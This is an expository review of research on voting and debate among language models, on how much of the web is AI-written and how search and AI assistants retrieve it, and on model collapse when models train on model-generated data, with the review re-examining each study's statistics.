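Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured how scattered wrong answers were on two sets of mathematics problems, with 200 attempts at each of 128 problems per set. On the MATH set, the most common answer was wrong for 4 to 26 percent of problems, depending on the model. On those problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 65 to 87 percent of all wrong attempts. Wrong answers were more scattered on AIME, a set of competition problems, where that share was 20 to 63 percent.

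They conclude that combining answers succeeds in mathematics because outside checks can discard wrong ones, not because agreement indicates truth. This understates what voting can do. On AIME, one model's most common answer was right for 96 percent of problems without any check, although its single attempts may have been nearly as accurate. An outside check, unlike a vote, can pick out a correct answer that appears only once in 200 attempts.

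### The best model or a typical one

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, which beat 11 of the 15 models. The models' average accuracy was 74.6 percent, so polling all of them would have gained almost ten points on average over picking one at random. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent, and someone already using it would have lost about six points by switching to the majority answer.

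Correlated errors and unequal skill both contributed to this result. If models with the same accuracies had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right more than 98 percent of the time. An equal vote also gives a model that is right 58 percent of the time as much influence as one that is right 90 percent of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This is weak evidence for the study's interpretation that the group "knows" nearly all the answers, because if fifteen people guessed blindly among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

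The choice of comparison also explains why studies of AI judges appear to conflict. In 2024, Verga and colleagues reported that panels of small, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli sees no contradiction with the finding that the best judge matches or beats the panel, because Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge. The difference nearly disappears among judges of similar strength. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

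Polling several models is most useful when the best model changes from task to task. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) showed photographs to three models and asked for the weight of a person, the weight of an object or the price of a product. No model was best on every task, and two tended to underestimate people's weight while the third overestimated it. The median of the three had the lowest average error of the methods they compared, while sampling each model repeatedly made no significant difference.

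Their main result, that the median outperformed 68 percent of individual guesses, is less impressive than it sounds. The median of three guesses lies between the other two, so at most one of them can be closer to the truth than the median is. The median would match or beat two thirds of the guesses, counting itself, even if all three models always erred in the same direction.

### Learning whom to trust

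If the correct answers to some past questions are known, they can be used to learn how much weight to give each model's vote, instead of counting all votes equally. Norris and Yanishevsky (2026) did this at the translation company Smartling in *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*. They used three to five models to check whether a machine translation contained an error serious enough to need human attention, then combined the models' answers into one decision with a regression fitted to human judgments.

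They report that the jury matched or beat its best member in nearly every condition, but in their 15 comparisons it was ahead in nine, tied in two and behind in four. Some of the gain came from better use of a single model's answers. In one comparison, the regression gave two of the three models almost no weight, so the jury relied almost entirely on the third. In three others, the jury had a large lead because it was compared with models whose "medium" ratings had been converted to the less accurate of two possible verdicts.

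Weighting votes helps less when the models share most of their errors. When Kohli weighted each vote by the model's past accuracy, the majority vote improved by 0.2 points on the first set of sentence pairs and not at all on the other three tasks. Weights that also accounted for the correlations improved the result on one task and worsened it on another. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate judges' reliability without an answer key, using only how the judges compare pairs of texts, and do better than plain averaging. Such a method can identify an erratic judge, but judges that all share a bias may look perfectly reliable.

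Choosing different members may help more than reweighting the same ones. Li and colleagues formed panels of the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models, then replaced up to two members. The best replacements ranked 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy, yet they raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points because the strong models they displaced were redundant. The researchers used the answer key to find these replacements, so the result shows that better panels exist but not how to find them for new questions.

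### AI forecasting crowds

Results are more encouraging in forecasting, perhaps because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. In the best-known early study, published in 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions and found it statistically indistinguishable from the combined forecast of 925 people. With so few questions, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference. Douven adds that it did not test whether the group could improve on its best member, or explain why combining forecasts might help.

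Douven's own study addressed both points, using the weak correlation between some models' errors described earlier. The study trained a regression and a small neural network on 160 older questions to combine the 15 models' forecasts. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended, both were more accurate than any single model or simple averages. The regression did about as well as the network, so the gain seems to come simply from weighting the models. The models were still substantially less accurate than the prediction market that supplied the questions.

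Two weaker models can sometimes replace a stronger one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information, in 16 overlapping comparisons. Each forecast was scored by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In 11 of the 16 comparisons, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, combined using learned weights, matched or beat the strongest forecaster. In all 16, at least one pair came within 5 percent of the strongest forecaster's score. Each comparison had about 70 possible pairs on average, so this is stronger evidence that good pairs exist than that a user could choose one beforehand. Adding more forecasters did not consistently help.

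In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) studied how best to divide five forecasts per question among several models. The best mix had two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third individually, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini barely reduced accuracy, since each could replace the other. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the mix on the same 113 questions they used to score it. They also allowed no more than three forecasts per model, which excluded taking all five from one model.

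Combining forecasts can also fail when one forecaster is much better than the rest. In a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that every combination scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The combinations included the top three models, all 20 models, and the best model paired with the best human. The simple methods used did not learn how much weight to give each forecaster, so weaker forecasters lowered the combined score.

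### Letting models see each other's answers

All of these panels combined separate answers. In a debate, each model also receives the others' answers and reasons and may revise its own answer before the final count. This could expose an error that a model would have missed alone, or spread an error from one model to others.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) compared voting and debate on 1,189 questions about events that had already happened. Three models received the same retrieved documents and had to work out each outcome. The best model, DeepSeek V3, was right 82.4 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right 83.4 percent of the time. After debate, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, which was lower than that of any model working alone and meant almost 90 fewer questions right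 than the vote. Kota attributes the loss to models giving up right answers for wrong ones that other models had argued confidently.

Every form of debate tried in *SLMJury* also did worse than the strongest participant, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. But the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a study in which discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models, though not in groups of copies of the same model. This may be because copies have the same knowledge and tendencies, so they add little to a discussion, while a different model can add something new. The study did not measure whether the mixed groups made more varied errors, so this explanation is untested.

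The documents the models read may matter as much as the choice of models. The same survey reports that giving each model different documents reduced herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same ones. Kota's three models had identical documents, so a misleading page could lead all of them to the same wrong answer before the debate began.

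## What happens when search systems retrieve AI-written text

Giving the models in a panel different documents makes their errors more independent only if the documents have separate origins. If one AI model wrote several of them, those documents may all contain the same mistake.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Estimates of how much of the web is synthetic text, meaning text that an AI model wrote or substantially rewrote, range from a tenth of pages to three quarters. The lowest comes from a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). It sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, took between January 2021 and July 2026.

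Pew ran the pages through Open Pangram, a language model that the company Pangram adapted to recognise AI writing. It scores a text from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI-generated, and Pew counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. This can include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot then reworked. In July 2026, 10 percent of pages scored at least 0.2. About 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did too, and most of those must be false positives.

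The 10 percent figure covers all web pages, including those older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, and they aren't a random subset, so the share among all new pages could be quite different. The share also varies by domain. In early 2026, the detector flagged 9.35 percent of .com pages, 4.59 percent of .org pages, 1.03 percent of .edu pages and 0.76 percent of .gov pages. The .edu and .gov figures are barely above the 0.2 to 0.6 percent flagged on those domains before ChatGPT.

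Most higher estimates count newer pages, longer pages or both. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published sites from the Internet Archive and kept only pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, covers only articles and lists, so it leaves out forums and category pages, where people have less use for AI. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between Pew's and Graphite's estimates to such differences in which pages were counted. A 2025 study by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), estimated that 74 percent of new pages include some AI content.

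The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrects for the detectors' errors.

| Study | Pages counted | Share AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The dated ones published since ChatGPT | 35% |
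| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only ones among them | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles and lists, early 2026 | 50% |

The gap between 10 and 33 percent for English pages needs explaining, because both studies used Open Pangram on Common Crawl. Correcting for errors accounts for little of it. If a detector catches a fraction *s* of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones, then

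true share = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Open Pangram caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English texts in benchmarks that did not overlap with its training data. Correcting for that detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent raises Pew's figure from 10 percent to 12.6 percent. Visokay and colleagues also excluded about 42 percent of all pages because they had too little text. If none of those pages contained AI writing, excluding them would raise the 12.6 percent to about 22. The detector's settings may account for the rest of the difference. It flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022 in their study, compared with 1 percent in Pew's, so it probably also caught more pages with light AI editing.

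Detectors can make correlated errors too. To check its results, Pew ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open one 96 percent of the time. Because most pages are human-written, the two would agree on about 90 percent by chance, and their agreement score, adjusted for chance, is 0.61. The check is even weaker for AI-written pages that the open detector misses. Visokay and colleagues tested a newer commercial version on known AI texts. It missed 36 percent of the texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4 percent of those that Open Pangram caught.

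They therefore paired Open Pangram with Binoculars, which instead detects AI text by measuring how predictable it is to language models. On human pages, the two raised false alarms together about as often as independent detectors would. But on one benchmark, their misses on AI text had a correlation of 0.27. The correction assumes no correlation, so it probably understates how much of the web is AI-written.

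### What AI assistants cite

The share of AI text in search results can be higher or lower than on the web as a whole, because search systems don't pick pages at random. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract text from 19,154 of the pages the assistants cited, and Pangram's detector classified about 16 percent of these as AI-written. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT.

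These estimates are low because the detector missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it misses AI-written text at that rate in general, the true share is about 23 percent, still below the 33 percent that Visokay and colleagues found among English pages.

Results differ for shopping and entertainment questions. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions, most of which asked it to compare named things such as restaurants or video games. In June 2026, 42.7 percent of those pages were AI-written, up from 38.9 percent in January. For the other questions, the June figure was 27.5 percent. Part of the difference from Allaham and Diakopoulos's results may come from the detection method, since Druck and Smith used GPTZero and counted texts of mixed authorship as AI-written.

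### One claim, several apparent sources

Circular reporting occurs when a second source seems to confirm a claim but took it from the first. AI makes this easy. A model answers a question, someone publishes the answer, a search system ranks the page, and another model cites it. A person who consults both models, or the page and the second model, then sees agreement between sources that share one origin.

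In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model Grok. The Guardian reported that the historian Richard Evans looked up his own entry and found that it named the wrong doctoral supervisor and the wrong predecessor as Regius professor at Cambridge.

By January 2026, ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia. When the Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, the model cited Grokipedia nine times, including in answers about Evans, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. The answers about Evans repeated previously discredited claims, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. Grokipedia's content also appeared in answers from Claude, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, and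 from Gemini and Perplexity, according to a Verge report excerpted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*.

When ChatGPT repeats a Grokipedia claim and cites Grokipedia as its source, the repetition adds no support for the claim, as with anything copied without checking. A careful reader can notice this from the citation, but loses that clue if someone pastes ChatGPT's answer into an article without the link.

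The Verge described Grokipedia as a minor source overall, and a dozen hand-picked questions can't show how often assistants use it. ChatGPT cited it on obscure subjects, such as the ownership of Iranian foundations, but not on heavily scrutinised ones, such as the HIV/AIDS epidemic. That pattern is more worrying, because obscure subjects have fewer other pages that could contradict a false claim.

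Some of Grok's text was already copied before it reached other models. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article about the day Monday matched Wikipedia's by 96 percent, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than Wikipedia alone. Records of the problem also contain AI-written text. The summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is labeled "AI generated".

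### Rewrites that crowd out the originals

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how the mix of search results changes as AI text accumulates, using 1,000 questions with known answers. For each question, they collected ten web pages through Google and had a small model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 articles, each combining a random selection of those pages. The model was told to write like a specialist in getting pages ranked. They added the articles to the pool one at a time, until AI-written pages made up two thirds of it.

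After each addition, a ranking program chose the ten best pages and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them. The ranking program was either BM25, which scores pages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, or GPT-5-nano itself.

| Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, GPT-5-nano |
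|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Synthetic pages made up about 80 percent of the top results, but accuracy hardly changed. This is because Yu and colleagues based the synthetic pages on the original ones, and 66.8 percent of the synthetic pages were correct, compared with 51.7 percent of the originals. An article that merges several pages is probably more likely to include the right answer than any one of those pages.

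The number of separate origins fell. At first, the top ten results were ten different web pages, but by the end about eight were rewrites of those pages by one model, GPT-5-nano. The rewrites contained no new measurement or first-hand report, which may be why more correct pages did not produce more correct answers. If the model misread an original, or followed the wrong page where two conflicted, its mistake could appear in several results. Someone who counted matching pages would then be far too confident in the answer, and average accuracy over 1,000 questions would not reveal the problem.

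The experiment favoured the synthetic pages in some respects. The writing model had instructions to include distinctive keywords from the originals, which BM25 weights heavily. In half of the tests, the same model wrote, ranked and used the articles. On the other hand, the "originals" came from Google results, so some may also have been AI-written.

In a second test, the added articles did not draw on the originals, and a model had replaced true facts in the added articles with plausible false ones. Only 38.4 percent of these pages were correct. BM25 still gave them 19 to 24 percent of the top ten places once they made up at least half of the pool, but GPT-5-nano ranked almost none of them that high. Answer accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2 to 65.6 percent, because the answering model almost never cited these pages. This result is reassuring about crude falsification but less so about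 a model's own mistakes, since a model is less likely to reject a false statement it would have made itself.

There are signs of a similar pattern on the real web. Dolezal and colleagues compared pages within each month's sample and found that AI-written pages were on average 33 percent more similar in meaning to each other than human-written pages were. This could partly reflect subject matter, if people use AI to write about a narrower range of topics. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors, but 33 months of data may be too few to detect a modest change in accuracy.

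### When a model retrieves its own answers

Yu and colleagues generated all of their articles from the original pages. On the web, a model may also retrieve pages based on its earlier answers, which were based on retrieved pages. Druck and Smith simulated this cycle. Both work for Graphite, the search-marketing firm, which has a commercial interest in how AI assistants choose what to cite.

Each simulation began with one question and at least five real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it. In every round, a model answered the question ten times from the pages it received. It then expanded one or more of those answers into web articles, which became available in the next round. The three designs differed in what happened to the earlier pages:

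- In "Replace All", new articles took the place of every page in every round.
- In "Replace One", a new article took the place of one original page per round.
- In "Search", the original pages stayed, one new article joined them per round, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages.

Druck and Smith called a question collapsed if the ten answers had become essentially the same. For comparison questions, such as which Twitch streamers are best, all ten had to name the same things. For other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, GPT-5.2 had to judge that the answers in every sampled pair were paraphrases of each other. The table gives the share of collapsed questions for GPT-5.2 Chat, the only model they tested in all three designs.

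| Design | Comparison questions, first round | Comparison questions, last round | Other questions, first round | Other questions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Search | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |

Of all 1,528 simulations, which also included Gemini and Claude models, 79.6 percent ended in collapse. About 8 percent already met the definition of collapse in the first round, before any self-written page existed. In a control without self-written pages, the answers kept their normal variation between random samples.

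Replacing a single page with self-written text ("Replace One") caused 23 percent of comparison questions to collapse, almost as many as the 29 percent that collapsed when every page was replaced ("Replace All").

The answers that survived were not necessarily the best ones. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different lists of streamers. Across the simulations, even items that all ten answers had named at the start dropped out 7 to 10 percent of the time. As in the urn with contagion, early chance differences shaped the later results, so ten identical final answers were no better evidence than one.

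The models also favoured their own pages. When self-written and original pages competed directly, the models cited 38.9 percent of the self-written ones, 9.4 percent of the AI-written originals and 7.4 percent of the human-written originals. Self-written pages tended to answer the question more directly, but that explains only part of the gap. Among pages that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited 38.2 percent of the self-written ones and 13.3 percent of the originals. AI authorship itself made no significant difference once Druck and Smith controlled for quality.

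It is unclear whether a model favours pages it wrote because it recognises its own style or because their conclusions match the answers it would give. If matching conclusions are the reason, a model might also favour pages by other models that tend to give the same answers, and errors could then spread between companies' assistants. Druck and Smith did not test whether one model favours another's pages.

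The simulations probably exaggerate how fast any real collapse would happen. They add no new human-written pages, although people keep publishing, and they add a steady stream of articles on a single question. New reviews or reports could bring lost answers back. Most of the questions also have no single right answer, so the results mainly measure a loss of variety rather than a rise in errors.

### Do search rankers favour AI text?

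Synthetic pages would spread faster if search programs ranked them above equally relevant human-written ones. The debate concerns dense retrievers, which convert a question and each passage into embeddings and rank the passages by how close they are to the question. In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues had the model Llama 2 rewrite human passages without changing their meaning. They found that dense retrievers tended to rank the rewrites above the originals, and called this "source bias". A later paper attributed the bias to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI text is usually easier to predict, and retrievers might treat that predictability as a sign of relevance.

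Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the bias in four retrievers but noticed that all four had received further training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions and relevant passages. They therefore compared retrievers before and after different kinds of training. The table shows how often one of them, Contriever, ranked the right human passage or its AI rewrite first on questions from the NQ320K collection.

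| Further training | Human version first | AI version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| NQ320K, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| NQ320K, AI rewrites | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Contriever preferred human text at first, and training could strengthen or reverse that preference, so a bias toward AI-written text is not built into dense retrievers. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, did not explain the bias either. Xion and Nejdl measured it with the retriever itself, and the version with lower perplexity ranked higher only about half of the time, as it would by chance.

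Their conclusion that MS MARCO consistently pushes retrievers towards AI text is too strong. They tested four retrievers on two collections, and AI text had the advantage in seven of the eight cases after MS MARCO training. But in three of the eight, its advantage was larger before that training. The comparison between the last two rows of the table is more convincing, because only the authorship of the training passages differs. In all eight comparisons, training on AI rewrites moved the retriever towards AI text. Developers who train rankers on pages from today's web could therefore create the bias unintentionally.

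AI text can also dominate search results without any such bias. BM25 has no training that could make it favour AI writing, but the AI rewrites filled 81 percent of its top places in Yu and colleagues' experiment because they suited its scoring rule.

Commercial search engines may offset both effects. Graphite reported in 2025 that people had written 86 percent of top Google results and 82 percent of the pages that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. One possible reason is that search engines can also use links between sites to rank pages. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages from the web's most prominently linked domains and on 27.5 percent of pages from the least linked. An engine that favours well-linked sites will therefore return less AI text, even if it doesn't check who wrote a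 page. This helps least with obscure questions, which well-linked sites may not cover.

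## What happens when models are trained on model output

People publish AI-generated text on the web, and some of it becomes training data for new models. Repeating this loop can cause model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes this as a degenerative process with two stages. Early on, the models lose rare content, the tails of the data distribution. Later, their output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

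Errors enter the loop in three ways. Samples are finite, so they leave out some rare items by chance. Models are limited, so they can misrepresent even perfectly known data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate humps will generate many values in the gap between them. Training is imperfect, and may miss the best parameters even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. If the model's limits were the only problem, all the error would appear in the first round, because a second bell curve can fit the output of the first exactly. Sampling and training can add new errors in every round.

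### A lost fact and a shrinking curve

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 random documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Suppose each model reproduces its training data perfectly, and each later model learns only from 1,000 documents generated by the previous one. Once the fact is missing from a sample, it can never return, and each new sample is another chance to lose it. After ten rounds of training, it is gone about 84 percent of the time. Rare content disappears first, because a fact that appears in one document in ten would almost never be missing from the first sample.

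The process stops only when all the documents are the same. Shumailov and colleagues show that an item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. A fact that starts in one of every 1,000 documents therefore disappears in 99.9 percent of runs and ends up in every document in the rest. Its average share across many runs stays at one in 1,000 throughout, so the average can hide the loss.

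Training on model output can reduce variety even in a simple statistical model. Suppose a program fits a normal distribution to 100 values, draws 100 new values from it, and repeats the process using only the new values. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The values lie closer to that mean than to the true mean, so the estimate is on average only 99/100 of the variance of the distribution they came from. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of the original.

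Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias but does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel, so a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original. The average variance over many runs stays at its original level, but only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. After 100 rounds, the median run has about 36 percent of its original variance.

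### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token passage from the collection and had it generate the next 64 tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process for nine generations.

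The experiment measured each model's perplexity on real articles it had not seen. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Training on real articles lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later models learned only from synthetic text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. The increase was minor when every round included a random 10 percent of the original data. The two versions also differed in how long each model trained, so the kept data may not account for the whole difference.

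The later models generated more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, and also some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The output also contained many repeated phrases. The researchers penalised repetition to rule it out as the cause of the decline, and perplexity doubled.

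The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This reduces variety by itself, so it could have made the decline faster than it would be elsewhere. But every synthetic passage continued a piece of real text, which kept the models closer to the original articles than free writing would have. This could have slowed the decline.

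### Replacing old data or keeping it

The two worked examples and the harsher version of the experiment all discard the original data after one round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with letting data accumulate. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories, starting each new model from scratch. Error on unseen original stories rose from round to round when each new model was trained only on its predecessor's stories, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

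The extra data does not explain the difference. When synthetic datasets grew just as fast but contained none of the original stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, TinyStories, so the originals did not have to be written by humans, only kept in the training data. Accumulation worked less well for generated pictures of faces, where the error kept rising slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

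Gerstgrasser and colleagues could prove why accumulation helps in linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Suppose each round supplies *T* examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². The first model's expected squared error is then

*V* = σ²*d* ÷ (*T* − *d* − 1)

Each model labels the examples for the next, and fresh noise enters every time. Earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that if each new dataset replaces the last, the error after *n* rounds is *nV*. If the datasets accumulate, it is

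*V* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds *V* × π²/6, or about 1.64*V*.

With replacement, each model takes on all the noise in its new dataset as well as the errors it inherits, so every round adds another *V*. With accumulation, the batch from round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the data, so its noise moves the model 1/*i* as far and adds *V*/*i*² to the squared error. The table also shows the intermediate case of synthetic datasets that grow but leave out the original data. In that case, the noise in round *i* averages out over *i* times as many examples and adds about *V*/*i*, so the error grows slowly but without limit.

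| Rounds | Replace | Replace with growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 *V* | 1 *V* | 1 *V* |
| 10 | 10 *V* | 2.9 *V* | 1.55 *V* |
| 100 | 100 *V* | 5.2 *V* | 1.63 *V* |
| 1,000 | 1,000 *V* | 7.5 *V* | 1.64 *V* |

Accumulation keeps the error from growing, but it doesn't make the models better. The first model's error remains in every later model, because the synthetic labels all derive from the first model and carry no new information about the truth. A developer in this setting would do best to keep the first model and ignore the synthetic data. The language models that improved with accumulation had also trained for more steps, which may be why they did better than the theory predicts.

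Keeping the original data can prevent most of the curve's shrinkage. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that if the program keeps its 100 original values and adds synthetic ones to them, the average variance never falls below 98 percent of the true variance. When synthetic values replaced the earlier ones, it fell to 37 percent after 100 rounds.

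A rare fact can't vanish from a pool that keeps the document mentioning it, but it can become rarer. If one document in 1,000 mentions the fact and no model repeats it, only one in 10,000 will mention it once the pool is ten times as large.

### When a small share of synthetic data matters

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. They prove that even 1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In their regression setting, a model trained on *n* examples, of which a fraction *p* are synthetic, has an expected squared error of about

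σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where *c*² is the average squared gap between the rule behind the synthetic labels and the true rule. The fitted model lands a fraction *p* of the way from the true rule to the synthetic one, which is where *p*²*c*² comes from. More data shrinks the noise term but not this one. It plays the same part as the squared shared bias, *b*², in the formula for a crowd's average.

The floor can be very low. With 100 inputs, and σ² and *c*² both equal to 1, the floor is 0.01 if 10 percent of the data is synthetic, and the noise term falls to that level at 10,000 examples. If 1 percent is synthetic, the floor is 0.0001, and the noise term falls to that level at a million examples.

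Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with synthetic ones. The synthetic stories slowed the improvement that more data brought. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not go that far.

At larger scale, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic rephrasings of web text did not harm performance. Training on textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often did, even when most of the mixture was natural text. Rephrasings may do less harm because their content comes from existing documents.

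### What accumulation needs

Accumulating data does not protect every kind of model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum-likelihood models trained on all the data so far, with an equal-sized batch of synthetic data added each round. After 100 rounds, only about 1 percent of the data is real. They prove that the models still stay close to the truth if the batches are large enough and small changes in a model's parameters make only small changes in its output. The required batch size grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

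Without that smoothness, collapse can come in the second round, with half of the data still real. In one construction by Barzilai and Shamir, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first fitted model is nearly perfect, but it assigns a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. About one time in five, its synthetic batch includes such a value. The second model then puts far too much probability there, because the family of models contains an extremely narrow spike that can fit the stray value very well. Barzilai and Shamir call the construction artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. They use it to show that keeping the original data is not enough on its own, contrary to what some earlier papers had suggested.

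In these results, real data is supplied only once, at the start. But people keep adding pages to the web, and developers can't reliably separate these from synthetic ones. Turgeman and Tirer therefore include both real and synthetic data in each batch, and fit a normal distribution to everything collected so far without distinguishing the two. Each round's new real data makes up some fraction of all the data collected up to then. The estimates converge to the true values if and only if the sum of these fractions over all rounds is infinite.

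If all batches are the same size, the batch in round *t* makes up about 1/*t* of the pool. If 1 percent of every batch is real, the sum is roughly 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the estimates converge. They still converge if the real share of each batch shrinks towards zero as slowly as 1/log *t*. If it shrinks as fast as 1/*t*, the sum is finite and some error never disappears.

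This seems to contradict the finding by Dohmatob and colleagues in *Strong Model Collapse* that a constant share of synthetic data leaves a permanent error, but the synthetic data comes from different sources in the two papers. Dohmatob and colleagues hold its quality fixed, as if one faulty model supplied it all. Turgeman and Tirer draw it from the latest model, so it improves as the model does. The web contains text from both old and new models, so it falls somewhere between these cases.

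Convergence can also be too slow to be useful in practice. Turgeman and Tirer show that the error of the estimated mean falls at the fastest possible rate when more than half of each batch is real, and more slowly the further the real share drops below half. For batches of equal size and a real share *r* below one half, the squared error falls roughly as *t*^(−2*r*), where *t* is the number of rounds. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many rounds if most of the data is real, but 32 times as many if only 10 percent is. Detecting and removing synthetic text could therefore still be worthwhile.

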